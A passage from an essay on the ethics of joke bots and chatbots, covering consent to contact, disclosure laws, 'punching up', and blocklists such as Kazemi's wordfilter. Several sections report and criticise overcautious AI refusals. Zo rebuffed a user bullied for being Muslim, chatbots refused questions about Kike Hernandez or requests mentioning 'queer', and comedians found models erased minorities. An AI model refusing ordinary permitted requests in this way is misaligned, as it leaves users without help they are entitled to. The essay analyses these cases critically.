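Companies have paid some attention to the user's consent. Business Insider reported in July 2025 that Meta's customisable chatbots could message people first, but only within 14 days of a conversation the user had started and if the user had sent at least five messages. This is a form of opt-in, although a person who sends five messages hasn't necessarily asked to be contacted again. Fortune reported that OpenAI's Dots, personal agents that the company opened in December 2026 to subscribers paying $20 a month, can send email on their own initiative through accounts that the user connects. Connecting an account shows that the user consents, but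 not that the people who receive the emails do.

Sloan (2026), in *Laying it on thick*, described a sharp increase in flattering, individually tailored emails promoting somebody's project. Apparently, the senders had asked an AI to find 500 suitable people and write to each from the sender's own account. Such an email breaks both of the bot makers' norms, since the recipient didn't ask for it and it appears that a person took the trouble to write it. An AI agent that identifies itself in an unrequested email breaks only the first norm. In September 2026, Schneier reproduced two unrequested emails in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* whose senders said they were AI agents, though Schneier allowed that a person might have been pretending.

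Kazemi complained to Autostraddle in 2016 that engineers seldom learn to think about the end user, "and especially not the people in proximity to the end user". Those people don't have an account with the company or any settings they can change.

### Disclosure laws

Legislators have adopted the norm against passing as a person, but in a narrower form than Kazemi's. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since August 2026, requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. A bot as alien as Kazemi's might therefore need no label. But a human first name wouldn't be enough to show people that they are dealing with AI. The law professor Woodrow Hartzog made this point about chatbots years earlier, in Stanford CIS's *Bots Need to Learn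 Some Manners*, and suggested that a bot introduce itself as an automated assistant.

California's 2018 bot law, SB 1001, prohibits using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote. SB 1001 would have allowed Olivia Taters to keep passing for a teenager, because the bot didn't sell anything or campaign for anyone. A second law, SB 243, has applied since January 2026 to companion chatbots, which offer users something like friendship. If a reasonable person could mistake such a chatbot for a human, its operator must give clear notice that it is not one. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must also remind the user of this at least every three hours during a continuing conversation.

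None of these three laws requires a sender to ask before making contact. It is also unclear whether receiving a single email from another person's assistant counts as "interacting directly" with an AI system under the EU rule. The email to Pike, with its notice at the bottom, would probably have satisfied all three laws.

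## Jokes at whose expense: punching up and punching down

A bot can leave strangers alone and still post jokes that demean them. Richardson wrote "Bots Should Punch Up" in November 2013, just after the first Bot Summit, to explain a rule he had learned gradually. Many programmers' first attempt at art was a bot, and Richardson thought they might not know a convention that comedians took for granted.

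### Richardson's argument

Richardson's case has roughly five steps:

1. Audiences allow comedians, artists and ventriloquists to say outrageous things that they wouldn't accept from other people.
2. This permission has a condition. Performers can mock themselves or someone of higher social status, but not someone of lower status.
3. A bot is a persona, like a ventriloquist's dummy, so its maker has the same permission under the same condition.
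4. If a joke really offends people, its teller has almost certainly broken the condition, because people "don't get offended randomly".
5. Makers should therefore design bots that punch up.

This leaves out jokes between equals, which are probably most of the jokes people tell.

Richardson illustrated the rule with two bots that searched Twitter for photographs people had posted of their own credit or debit cards. @CancelThatCard told each person to cancel the card and get a new one. @NeedADebitCard only retweeted the pictures, which let anyone find them in one place. Its profile claimed that it was also trying to warn people, but Richardson thought its name gave a better idea of its purpose. A maker who relied on Twitter's terms of service to decide what was ethical would have picked the wrong bot, because the terms allowed retweeting but prohibited sending stock messages to people who hadn't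 asked for them. @CancelThatCard therefore counted as a spammer and was constantly in trouble.

@NeedADebitCard and @CancelThatCard show the gap between what is ethical and what a platform allows, but they illustrate punching up poorly, because @CancelThatCard mocks nobody. O'Leary advised makers to ask whether their bot is punching at all, as well as in which direction. Social status also doesn't explain what is wrong with @NeedADebitCard. Richardson described it as an invitation to steal money from teenagers, but a bot that collected pictures of bankers' cards would also invite theft. The main wrong is exposing anyone to theft, though the harm is worse for teenagers because they can less easily spare the money.

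@RealHumanPraise is a better example because it did mock people, including Michelle Malkin, a conservative commentator. Richardson had no qualms about mocking her, because she had more influence over world affairs than he would ever have. But some of the film reviews the bot recycled were sexist, and he thought a sexist joke about Malkin would be an attempt to put her below him. He went through thousands of review excerpts to remove the worst.

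That work implies a subtler rule than the one in the essay's title. A maker has to consider what a joke mocks someone for, as well as who that person is. Malkin's influence made her a fair target for a joke about her politics or her employer, but not for one about her being a woman, because a sexist joke about her also demeans women who have no such influence.

### Offence as evidence

Richardson wanted bots that would offend some people by design, more like George Carlin, a stand-up comedian known for provoking authority. The only such bot he knew of was Kazemi's @AmIRiteBot. He thought existing bots weren't very political, and noted that Fox's own chief White House correspondent, Ed Henry, followed @RealHumanPraise, which suggested that its satire wasn't very harsh. He compared bot makers to 1950s nightclub comedians who told safe jokes and were terrified that something worse might slip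 out.

This wish is hard to reconcile with the fourth step of his argument. If offence almost certainly shows that a joke punched down, then a bot that regularly offends people by punching up should be almost impossible. Richardson might have replied that such bots were rare in 2013, so offence usually did come from a joke that accidentally targeted someone weaker. But then whether offence shows that a joke punched down depends on what kind of jokes the bot tells.

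The share of a bot's offensive jokes that punch down depends on what else it posts, as some invented figures show. Suppose a cautious maker's bot posts 100 jokes, of which 20 punch down. Of those 20, 16 offend somebody, as do 8 of the other 80, so two-thirds of the 24 offensive jokes punch down. Now suppose a political satirist's bot posts the same 20, but 32 of its other 80 jokes offend somebody. Only a third of its 48 offensive jokes punch down. The satirist can't learn much from the number of complaints without looking at who is complaining and why.

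A lack of complaints is weak evidence that a bot's jokes are harmless. Kazemi told Autostraddle that a minority of Two Headlines' fans particularly enjoyed its jokes about men in dresses. The people those jokes demeaned may have stopped reading instead of complaining.

The philosopher Ronald de Sousa's *The Rationality of Emotion* (1987) offers a way of judging jokes that doesn't depend on complaints. It argues that some jokes are funny only to people who share a certain attitude, and that a listener can't adopt the attitude just for the length of the joke. Many people would dispute the second claim, having laughed at jokes whose attitudes they reject. The first claim fits Kazemi's objection that the dress jokes rest on the idea that a man in a dress is intrinsically hilarious. A maker can ask what readers would have to believe to laugh, and can often answer without ranking anybody. The question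 also works for a bot, which has no attitudes of its own, because it concerns the readers' attitudes.

### Who outranks whom

Richardson judged Malkin's standing by her influence. Elsewhere in the essay he judged it by group, warning other white men that most grey areas would not favour them. These measures can conflict. A woman who runs a television network has more influence than an unemployed man, but a joke about her sex can still demean her. Standing also varies by country. Christians are a large majority in some and a persecuted minority in others, and a bot may have readers in both.

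O'Leary added a difficulty specific to bots: nobody quite knows what standing a bot has. A joke that makers can tell because of their own situation may come across badly from a bot. A woman's joke about women, for example, might sound quite different coming from an account that readers can't identify. If the bot takes its maker's standing, readers need to know who the maker is, and often they don't. If it takes its persona's standing, Olivia Taters could make jokes as a teenage girl that Dubbin, an adult television writer, could not. If a program has no standing and ranks below everyone, every insult it posted would count as punching up.

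The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2017) uses the term "satire by algorithm" for jokes in which a bot generates new examples of a category to show how mechanical that category is. According to Nguyen, the bot often has to be dumb and obvious for the joke to work. @RealHumanPraise used this method to satirize the fake online accounts that, as the journalist David Folkenflik had reported, Fox News used to defend itself. The target of such a joke is whoever produces the formula, often a company or newspaper with high standing.

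Nguyen adds that people who see only one or two posts miss much of the joke, because the sharpest part is working out the rules. This is a serious drawback on Twitter, where posts circulate one at a time. A regular reader of Two Headlines might take a post about an actor's red carpet dress as satire of celebrity journalism, while someone who saw only a screenshot of it would just see a joke about a man in a dress.

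### The Two Headlines filter

These jokes usually took the form "[Male celebrity] looks stunning in her red carpet dress". The bot made them by accident when it put a man's name into a headline about a woman. In *Transphobic joke detection*, Kazemi estimated that one appeared every couple of weeks, or about one in every 200 posts. The wordfilter blocklist couldn't catch them because none of the words is offensive. Kazemi had started on a fix and dropped it, but the diverse crowd at a programmers' conference in June 2015 inspired him to finish it there.

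Before each swap, the program now made a check:

1. It took the first word of the old subject and the first word of the new one, and treated both as first names.
2. It looked up each name in gender-probability, a software package that Kazemi had built from US and UK name records. The package gives the likely gender of a name and recognises that some, such as Casey, are ambiguous.
3. If the package classed one name as male and the other as female, the program threw the joke away and made a new one.
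4. In every other case, the joke went ahead.

After this change, the bot could still claim that Hillary Clinton had talked about growing up as a little Palestinian girl, but not that Bruce Willis had.

The method makes both kinds of error. The program rejected a swap between the rapper Sean Combs and the film *Star Wars*, because the package classed "Star" as a female first name. It must also have blocked many harmless swaps between men and women, because it did not check the rest of the headline. For example, replacing a man's name with a woman's in a headline about a finance minister's resignation need not make it a joke about gender.

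The false negatives occur because the code compares the two genders only if the lookup finds both names, so a swap with an unrecognised name passes. A stage name could get through, as could a subject that starts with a title such as "President". Names rare in the United States and Britain are more likely to be missing from the records, so the filter probably worked less well on headlines about people from elsewhere. Kazemi called the code simplistic and said that it made sense only for this one bot. He advised programmers to avoid guessing people's gender in general, but justified the exception by saying that he was looking for a pattern in language and had no interest in categorising people.

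Kazemi's post recommended Richardson's essay, but his code doesn't rank people by status. It rejects replacing a woman's name with a man's, or the reverse. Kazemi made the judgement about status himself when he decided that the jokes denigrated people who didn't deserve it. He then looked for a mechanical rule that would catch most of those jokes.

### Ten good jokes for one bad one

Kazemi was happy to throw away ten possibly good jokes if that stopped one that was definitely bad. This implies a threshold for blocking. Suppose a draft has probability p of being bad, and publishing a bad joke is r times as bad as losing a good one. The expected loss is then p × r from publishing the draft and 1 − p from discarding it. Discarding is better when p × r is greater than 1 − p, or equivalently when p is greater than 1 / (r + 1). With r = 10, the bot should block any draft with more than a 1 in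 11 chance of being bad, or about 9 per cent. Kazemi did not say that eleven good jokes would be too many to lose, so his real threshold may have been lower.

A random Two Headlines joke had a 1 in 200 chance of being bad, far below this threshold. So the calculation supports keeping the bot running and blocking only the riskier swaps. Kazemi didn't report how many drafts the filter rejected, so it's uncertain whether the filter met the ten-to-one standard. To meet it, the filter could reject at most 11 drafts in 200, ten good and one bad. If 25 of every 200 drafts swapped a man and a woman, the filter would reject 24 good jokes for each bad one.

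Even that might have been justified, since a joke bot can make another draft. A chatbot that refuses a request has no replacement to offer. If a needless refusal is half as bad as a harmful joke, then r is 2 and the threshold rises to 1 in 3.

Counting jokes also leaves out their effect on who reads the bot. Parrish told Autostraddle that she was grateful for the filter because without it she couldn't have been in the audience of Two Headlines. One bad post every two weeks had been enough to spoil the other 199 for her. She suggested that makers ask who gets to be in the audience for their work, since those who don't ask will end up making it for people just like themselves. This question seems a better basis for the norm than Richardson's ranking, because a maker can find out whom a joke drives away, at least by asking them, even where nobody agrees on who outranks whom.

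### A stand-up routine on Twitch

In February 2023, a much more sophisticated program began a similar kind of joke. *Nothing, Forever* was a parody of the sitcom *Seinfeld* that Mismatch Media, a small studio, generated with OpenAI's language model GPT-3 and other programs and streamed continuously on the video site Twitch. According to Kotaku, its Jerry Seinfeld character, Larry Feinberg, said at a comedy club that he was thinking of doing a bit claiming that being transgender is a mental illness, that all liberals are secretly gay, or that transgender people are ruining society. He remarked that no one was laughing. Twitch suspended the channel for 14 days.

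Skyler Hartle, one of the show's creators, blamed a change of model. The show normally used a version of GPT-3 called Davinci. When Davinci went down, the creators switched to Curie, an older and weaker version, to keep the show on the air. Curie generated the routine. Hartle told Kotaku that OpenAI's moderation tools had worked with Davinci but not with Curie, and that the creators had mistakenly believed they were using the tools correctly.

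These statements don't fit together well, and Gizmodo reported that the creators had never put the moderation system in place. If that is right, Davinci had also run without moderation, and presumably had just not written anything bad enough to reveal this. The creators promised to turn the system on before the show returned, to look for a second system as a backup, and to stop using Curie as a substitute.

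Hartle was "super embarrassed" and said the remarks did not reflect the company's values. Kazemi had been harder on himself in 2015. He apologised to trans people in particular, and admitted he had failed to hold the bot to his own standards. He had less excuse, since he had known about the dress jokes for a long time, while Hartle seems to have learned of the problem when everyone else did.

It is not clear that Larry told a joke. Evan Urquhart, a transgender journalist, thought he had not. Urquhart wrote in *Transphobic AI Seinfeld!* that the program had strung together phrases that seemed to come from the extreme right and then added a remark that nobody was laughing. Urquhart thought this was an accurate imitation of much human stand-up.

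Commenters on Slashdot's *AI-Generated 'Seinfeld' Show Banned on Twitch After Transphobic Standup Bit* disagreed about who the joke targeted. One said it targeted the AI, which was failing to imitate a comedian who was failing to be funny, and not trans people at all. The routine ends with Larry asking where everybody went, which gives this reading some support. Another commenter, who is trans, partly agreed but thought that jokes about a marginalised group, even indirect ones, might be best left to its members. An AI is not a member of any such group, so it should probably avoid these jokes.

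This anonymous comment carries little authority, but it suggests an answer to O'Leary's question about a bot's standing. A comedian who belongs to a group can often joke about it in ways that outsiders can't. A bot is an outsider to every group, so it doesn't have that permission, whatever its maker's background. This limit would rule out fewer jokes than it seems to, since a bot could still mock politicians for their decisions or a newspaper for its headlines.

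### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, forbids hateful content directed at "protected groups", including slurs, insults and demeaning language based on traits such as race, religion, gender, sexual orientation and disability. In its examples, the model should refuse to think up taunts aimed at a gay pupil, list reasons for putting Christians in camps, or write an advertisement for a flatmate that excludes white people. OpenAI's reasoning in these cases doesn't depend on the group's standing, so the rule protects majorities as well as minorities.

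The model may mock people who ask to be mocked. In one of OpenAI's examples, a short, balding computer science professor wants the model to roast him. The approved answer makes fun of his height and hairline, and OpenAI counts a refusal as an error. In another example, a user merely complains that a colleague types slowly, and OpenAI counts a sarcastic joke about the colleague as an error. The professor outranks most people, but the model may mock him because he asked, which is closer to the bot makers' opt-in rule than to Richardson's rule about status.

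OpenAI does not let users or the businesses that build on the model lift the ban on hateful content. The rule against gratuitous abuse of individuals is a default, so a user can override it by explicitly asking for abuse, as long as the request breaks no other rule.

In October 2026 OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec, which its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes as organised around underlying values, including minimising harm. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged them similar in philosophy and in practice, so the rule about groups has probably survived the reorganisation.

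OpenAI's rule probably didn't come from the bot makers. "Protected groups" is a term from discrimination law and platforms' rules. It was in Twitch's guidelines on hateful conduct when Twitch suspended *Nothing, Forever*. Richardson's rule came from comedy, and OpenAI's rule lacks its central idea that the teller's standing matters.

Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write that they generally favour good values and judgement over strict rules, which they reserve mainly for cases where mistakes would be very serious or where people could exploit the lack of a firm commitment. They want Claude, Anthropic's model, to weigh the interests of third parties as well as its users' instructions. The target of a joke is usually a third party, and Claude could take the target's standing into account, as a thoughtful comedian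 would, or it could decide to treat two groups alike. Askell and colleagues concede that judgement is less predictable and harder to evaluate than a rule, so outsiders may struggle to tell which of these Claude is doing.

### Treating groups alike or weighing their standing

The case for treating groups alike is mostly practical. A comedian and an audience can see each other, but a chatbot can't see who is typing, so if it allowed certain jokes only to members of a group, anyone could claim to be a member. OpenAI applies the same reasoning to political persuasion. Its model should not tailor political arguments even to users who ask for it, because people could pretend to be the person they want to manipulate. A company that judged jokes by the target's social standing would also have to rank religions and ethnic groups in each country, and few people would trust it to do that. And a uniform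 rule is easy to test, since anyone can change the group named in a request and compare the answers.

One argument against a uniform rule is that the same joke doesn't do the same harm to everyone. A gay pupil may hear a taunt several times a day, and each one adds to the harm, whereas a joke about a secure majority is usually aimed at people who hear few of them. The rule may also miss people whose low standing has little to do with race, religion or the other listed grounds. Homeless people, for instance, might have to rely on the weaker rule against abuse, which concerns individuals and which a user can override.

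OpenAI's rules also hinder satire. They allow depictions of hateful content from an objective point of view, in a critical, analytical or educational context. That suits a history teacher better than a comedian, because a satirist often ridicules a bigot by speaking as the bigot, which is hardly objective.

The uniform rule seems better for a model that answers millions of strangers, because the model usually lacks the facts it would need to weigh each case. A hobbyist with one bot that made one kind of joke could have those facts. Kazemi knew exactly which jokes Two Headlines was making and whom they hurt, yet he too finally gave the program a uniform rule.

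### Comedians and generated pictures

*A Robot Walks into a Bar* (Mirowski, Love and colleagues, 2024) describes workshops held in August 2023 at the Edinburgh Festival Fringe and online. Twenty professional comedians who already used AI in their work wrote material with language models, completed a questionnaire and discussed the results. Participants complained that the models' safety measures erased minority groups and their perspectives, which they called censorship. One said a model refused to write a comic monologue about Asian women but wrote one about a white man.

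If that was typical, the models of 2023 did not treat groups alike, whatever their makers intended. They apparently avoided any joke that mentioned certain minorities, including jokes that members of those minorities might want to tell about themselves. Richardson's rule would have allowed those, since it lets people mock themselves. Most of the comedians also found the output bland. One compared it to "cruise ship comedy material from the 1950s". Richardson had used the same decade ten years earlier to describe the timidity of Twitter bots. Twenty people's experience with models since replaced can't show how often current ones refuse, but it does show a drawback of caution that a count of harmful jokes would miss.

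Saumure, De Freitas and Puntoni (2025), in *Humor as a window into generative AI bias*, had ChatGPT generate images and then asked it to make them funnier, which gave them 600 images from 150 prompts. The funnier versions contained fewer people from groups that face stereotypes about race or gender, and more people who were old, fat or visually impaired.

The researchers described the first set of traits as more politically sensitive than the second. One possible explanation is that companies correct their models where the public complains most, and the humour then shifts to people whose portrayal draws fewer complaints. If so, the weakness in treating offence as evidence would apply on a much larger scale. But the audit recorded who appeared in the pictures, and a person in a funny picture is not always the butt of the joke.

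## Blocking words in a bot's output

Kazemi had to write special code to catch the dress jokes, because none of their words was offensive. Slurs seemed easier to catch, since a program can recognise a word without understanding it. Kazemi's solution was the wordfilter package of September 2013, which academic critics of blocklists later used as their example.

### Choosing the words

Kazemi made the list in May 2012, after Metaphor-a-Minute posted its slur. He searched for an existing list and found one that Urbano Alvarez had compiled a few years before, with 458 "bad words". It looked like something for a children's chat room, and it included "hacker", "dominatrix" and "porn", all of which Kazemi wanted the bot to be able to mention. After talking it over with his spouse, he decided he cared only about words people use to denigrate particular groups. He cut Alvarez's list to about 30 words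 and added about 15 of his own.

Kazemi took the blocklist from chat moderation and changed its purpose. He kept racist, sexist and ableist terms on his list, calling them "words of oppression", and promised never to add "shit" or "fuck".

Some of the words also have innocent meanings. "Bitch" can mean a female dog, but the bot might have posted "a woman is a bitch", and Kazemi did not want to argue on Twitter that it was about dogs. Random metaphors invite readers to find a meaning, so he could not fairly object if they found an insult. He would have accepted a post that called a certain word an unacceptable slur, but a person would have had to check every post to allow that exception, so he blocked the word there too.

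Kazemi already knew of a filter with an awkward side effect. Ian Bogost, whose book had inspired Kazemi to make bots, had put a random image picker on the website of a philosophy symposium about objects. It showed the dean of a women's college a picture of a woman in a Playboy bunny outfit. Bogost eventually excluded pictures tagged "sexy", "woman" or "girl" as well as a word such as "object" or "thing". This stopped the site from presenting women as objects, but it also removed many of its pictures of women.

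### How wordfilter checks a text

Kazemi's instructions for programmers, which he published on the code-sharing site GitHub as dariusk's *wordfilter*, describe a very simple procedure:

1. The package loads Kazemi's list. A bot maker can add words, remove them or clear the list and start again.
2. It ignores the difference between capital and small letters.
3. It looks for each entry anywhere in the text, including inside longer words.
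4. If it finds at least one, it returns "true". Otherwise it returns "false".
5. The maker's own code decides what to do next.

The instructions demonstrate this with the word "zebra". Suppose the list contains "zebra" and the two slurs that form the first four letters of "homogenous" and "Pakistan". A whole-word match, which compares each entry only with complete words, would give different results from Kazemi's substring match:

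| Text | Substring match | Whole-word match |
|---|---|---|
| This string has ZEBRA in it | blocks | blocks |
| A herd of zebras | blocks | passes |
| A homogenous mixture | blocks | passes |
| Flights to Pakistan | blocks | passes |
| The farmer shot the baby | passes | passes |

Whole-word matching correctly allows "homogenous" and "Pakistan". But if "zebra" were a slur, "zebras" would get through unless the maker had listed it separately. Compounds are a bigger problem, because people keep joining words to make new slang. Kazemi said he couldn't keep up with it, and was willing to block "homogenous" and "Pakistan" to avoid missing slurs.

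He could have kept both words with a list of exceptions. The program would first set aside "Pakistan", "Pakistani" and "homogenous", then check what was left. This would still catch new compounds, but it would need a few more lines of code and some upkeep. None of the commands in Kazemi's instructions does this. A maker who wants a bot to mention Pakistan can remove the entry that blocks it, but then the slur gets through too.

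Whether the loss matters depends on how one counts it. Suppose a news bot drafts 10,000 harmless headlines, 50 of which mention Pakistan, and the filter blocks those 50 and no others. Its overall false positive rate is only 0.5 per cent, but its rate for headlines that mention Pakistan is 100 per cent. A reader in Lahore would see no headlines from the bot that mention their country.

Anyone could propose an addition to the list, but Kazemi warned that it was mainly for his own projects and that he might not agree. People who disagreed with him could still make their own version, because he released the package under a licence that lets anyone copy and change it. In *Poem Bot*, another hobbyist, Howard, describes writing a separate list after a bot that shared published poems posted a line about spilling the blood of a group it named with a slur. Howard could list slurs only in English, so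 Howard restricted the bot to English poems. Kazemi had made a similar choice for Metaphor-a-Minute, not worrying about English words that are slurs in other languages.

The list kept growing. In *From Guard Rails to Epic Fails* (2024), Tony Veale, a computer scientist in Dublin, counted about ten times as many entries as the seven words that the comedian George Carlin said in 1972 could never be used on television. Carlin's words were vulgar, and Kazemi deliberately allowed several of them. Veale found that wordfilter also blocked "idiot", "crazy", "dumb" and "lunatic", and objected that it treats these as no more tolerable than the worst racial slur. He lists "snigger", "homology" and the English town of Scunthorpe among its false positives.

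### A slur with an innocent meaning

The bot @blessthisdoobie, which paired verbs with rhyming nouns, posted the n-word even though its maker had a more sophisticated filter than Kazemi's. The maker, who posts as Hatkirby, explained the failure in Four Island's *RE* after a follower reported the post.

The bot used verbly, a language library Hatkirby had written. It stores meanings and spellings separately because words with different meanings can share a spelling. "Tweet", for instance, can mean a bird's call or a post on Twitter. Much of its data came from WordNet, a database of English that links the entry for "ethnic slur" to words that are ethnic slurs. The bot first chose a verb that rhymed with at least one noun outside that group, then chose one of those nouns.

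The filter therefore checked the noun's meaning and didn't check the verb, since no verbs in the data were ethnic slurs. But the data contained some very obscure words spelled the same as a slur, and the bot chose one of these as its verb. Hardly any reader would have known the word's harmless meaning.

Hatkirby changed the bot to reject any noun spelled the same as a slur, whatever the noun's meaning, and applied the same test to verbs. Hatkirby also replaced the category "ethnic slur" with the wider "derogation", which included other kinds of slur and a few innocent words, and accepted those false positives for the same reason as Kazemi. Hatkirby then updated the other bots that used the library to choose words, which brought the total to 16.

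Kazemi's cruder filter would have caught the post, because it checks only spelling. Most readers also go by spelling when they see a word they think they recognise. Unlike Kazemi's, the repaired filter compares whole words, so it should let "snigger" through. But it would miss any slur that WordNet doesn't label as derogatory.

### Two bots that went through the dictionary

@fuckeveryword worked alphabetically through an English word list, posting each word with "fuck" in front of it. Partway through the letter N, it posted a string of racial insults, including the n-word. Twitter, which was removing extremist accounts at the time, suspended it. The Outline's *The bot that tweeted “fuck” in front of every word was doomed* reports that it had received several warnings in the previous year and one temporary suspension.

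One of its creators, who gave his name as George Miller, had refused to remove slurs. He said he had yet to see a school ban the dictionary, and argued that slurs are part of the language, that the context was very clear, and that leaving words out would undercut the idea of the bot.

Miller admitted adding words to the list for comic effect, including "anime", which weakened this defence because the bot was then not a faithful copy of a dictionary. The bot also put "fuck" in front of every word, which a dictionary doesn't do. The result is silly with "igloo", but insulting with the name of a people or a religion. People had already complained about what the bot posted when it reached "Allah" and "jews". A blocklist of slurs would not have stopped those posts, because neither word is a slur, and Kazemi's wouldn't have blocked the swearing either.

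Parrish's @everyword, which @fuckeveryword parodied, posted each word by itself. P-DPA's *@everyword* counts 109,229 posts, one every half hour from November 2007 to June 2014. Parrish had found the word list online and could not remember where. "It's not the OED," she says in Electronic Literature Directory's *@everyword*, meaning the *Oxford English Dictionary*. An unknown compiler had therefore decided which slurs were in the list, though Parrish could have searched all of it before the bot posted anything.

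A substring filter would have suited this bot badly, because it would have dropped "snigger" and "homology" from an account meant to post every word. Matching whole words against a list of 70 entries would have removed at most one word in about 1,560. The bot's claim to post every word would still have been false, but few followers would have noticed.

Whether @everyword needed even that depends on how a slur does harm. Parrish told Autostraddle in 2016 that when language is harmful, "it's because of the intention behind it", and that intention is not reliably present in the text. By that reasoning, a slur in an alphabetical list of words insults nobody. But @everyword posted each word separately, so a follower could have shared a slur with somebody as an insult. Kazemi was less tolerant of slurs without context. When a reader compared Metaphor-a-Minute to spilled Scrabble tiles, he pointed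 out that the publishers of the official Scrabble dictionary kept removing slurs from it, even though players hardly care what the words mean.

### What a list misses

Parrish concluded from her view of intention that nobody can make a program whose language is always harmless. Insults, threats and intimidation operate below the surface of language, she said, but a program has little to work with except the surface and whatever context somebody can turn into data. Makers therefore could not "set it and forget it" with a bot that could say as many things to as many people as Tay.

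Her premise seems too strong. Nobody intended the dress jokes in Two Headlines, yet they kept Parrish herself out of its audience. The conclusion still holds if harm depends on both what a speaker meant and how readers understand the words, because a blocklist can't detect either.

Veale gives three examples from @ReadMeLikeABot, which recommended books to people who summoned it with a hashtag. In one post, the bot said it had become "as emotional as a woman" only after reading *Hamlet*. This is plainly sexist, but no sensible blocklist would include "emotional" or "woman". In another, it said it used to be as charming as a photo album of the Holocaust, until it read a novel by Amy Tan. That post started a lively exchange about books. The bot's own blocklist stopped a third comparison because that comparison contained the word "rape".

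The blocklist was useful there, and its makers seldom expected it to do more. In a Motherboard interview that The Outline quotes, Kazemi called wordfilter "a baseline thing" that kept his bots from ever saying the n-word. Higgins said in the same interview that stopping a bot from posting slurs took one more line of code. He was right about the code, but someone still has to choose which words to block.

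### Companies' longer lists

In 2016 Coca-Cola invited people to add cheerful captions to animated pictures. The company put a large word filter on the campaign. The year before, pranksters had tricked its official bot into repeating parts of Hitler's *Mein Kampf*. Bogost, the owner of the image picker, ran an English dictionary through the app to find out which words it refused. Veale recounts that these included "capitalism", "igloo" and "taco".

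Few of these words were offensive by themselves, but somebody might have used them in a racist phrase or an attack on the company. Kazemi could keep his list to about 45 words because he was looking for words that demean people, while a company looking for words that might embarrass it will find many more.

GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, had a blocklist of 1,170 words, roughly 17 times as long as Kazemi's was when Veale counted it. NYU Tandon's *Banned* quotes Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at New York University, who called it "really just a list of bad words". He thought some entries were there more to avoid embarrassment than to protect users. He also guessed that companies added such safeguards not only out of altruism but also to avoid being the subject of the next viral thread about AI gone wrong.

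GitHub stored its list as hashes, scrambled codes that let a program check for a word without showing the list to anyone who opens the file. Veale notes that companies usually keep their blocklists secret, which makes them harder to evade. But secrecy also prevents the people whose words are on a list from finding out and objecting. Kazemi published his list, so anyone who objected to losing the word "Pakistan" could tell him.

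Secrecy also makes it hard to contest a mistake. Twitter suspended @BotOnBotAction, a bot that invented colours to describe people, after a post that included "redneck-red" and "ass-brown". In its notice, Twitter cited its whole rule on hateful conduct, which covers everything from race to serious disease, without saying which part the post had broken. Veale suspects that a filter reacted to one or more of the words, but he couldn't confirm this from outside Twitter.

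### Zo and the word "Muslim"

Microsoft released Zo, a chatbot with the persona of a teenage girl, a few months after withdrawing Tay. Quartz's *Microsoft’s politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one* describes more than a year of conversations with it. The journalist sent pairs of similar messages and compared the replies:

- To "I get bullied sometimes", Zo replied with sympathy and asked what had happened. When the message ended "for being Muslim", it answered that it had no interest in chatting about religion, or gave some other stock refusal.
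- A remark about having church on Sunday got a friendly answer. A remark that a song had played at the writer's bar mitzvah got a rebuff.

If the user kept raising such a subject, Zo ended the conversation. For a time it reacted badly even to "Iraq" and "Iran" in a greeting. Microsoft softened some of these reactions after Quartz asked about them, but declined to explain why Zo reacted badly to "bar mitzvah".

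The evidence comes from one person's chats in an opinion piece, with no count of how often each reply occurred. Microsoft said Zo combined machine learning, semantic models, rules and human intervention, so a plain word list may not have been responsible. But the paired messages are a good test, and they show that Zo behaved as if it had a blocklist, because changing a few words completely changed the reply.

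Zo's filter also differed from Kazemi's Wordfilter in that it reacted to what a person had written, while Wordfilter checked what a bot was about to post. When Wordfilter blocked a harmless draft, nobody knew, but Zo's false positives were replies to a person, who in the Quartz test had just mentioned being bullied.

Researchers had already criticised this kind of caution. In *Let's Talk About Race*, Schlesinger, O'Hara and Taylor (2018) wrote that the blocklist was still the default protection against racist chatbots in 2017. They singled out Kazemi's remark about losing a few words, and replied that Pakistan "isn't just a word, it's an entire country" and that blocking it would make the country and its diaspora invisible. They also quoted the novelist Gloria Naylor, who remembered Black adults in her grandmother's living room using the n-word among themselves with a quite different meaning,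 a use that a blocklist cannot allow while still blocking the slur.

Their criticism is fairer to chatbots than to Kazemi. He wrote wordfilter for programs that made jokes and metaphors out of random words. Those programs had no duty to discuss any particular subject, whereas a chatbot that offers to talk about anything seems to have some duty to talk about a user's religion or country. But Kazemi also put the package online for other people's bots, and he couldn't know what those bots would be for.

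Removing the list would not have made Zo good at talking about race. Schlesinger and colleagues told it about A Tribe Called Red, a Canadian group that mixes hip-hop with Indigenous music. When asked for its opinion, Zo answered "Choctaw", the name of a people from the south-eastern United States. It recognised many white, male electronic bands but struggled with the names of Black hip-hop artists. The researchers recommended collecting conversations about race for chatbots to learn from, and having a bot call in more specialised bots when a subject was beyond it, both of which take much more work than adding a line to a blocklist.

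### Blocking people's names

A person's name can also contain a slur, or be spelled like one. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bing Chat and ChatGPT-4 Reject Queries That Mention Kike Hernandez* reports that the two chatbots would not answer questions about the baseball player, whose first name is spelled like a slur for Jews. They also refused questions about the origin of a homophobic slur and about reviews of a book by the law professor Randall Kennedy that has the n-word as its title. The chatbots apparently reacted to spelling regardless of meaning, while @blessthisdoobie's filter had the opposite fault of considering only meaning.

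People who use a former slur to describe themselves have had the same trouble. WIRED reported in 2021 that the chat program Rocket.Chat had censored the word "queer" at an event held by Queer in AI, a group of researchers. Autostraddle's *How AI Erases Queer Content* says that Microsoft Copilot refused to make an image of "a queer person", and attributes the refusal to a ban on the word because of its history as an insult. That is plausible, but a classifier could have produced the same refusal, and the user sees only that the request failed.

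In late 2024, ChatGPT stopped with an error whenever an answer would have included the name David Mayer. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, and fixed the problem. Several other names caused the same error, including Jonathan Turley, an American law professor, and Brian Hood, an Australian politician. Both men had complained that ChatGPT falsely accused them of wrongdoing, so OpenAI probably blocked their names to prevent more false accusations.

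Blocking a person's name is an easy way to stop a bot from making false statements about them, but it also blocks every true statement about that person and about anyone else with the same name.

### Classifiers beside the lists

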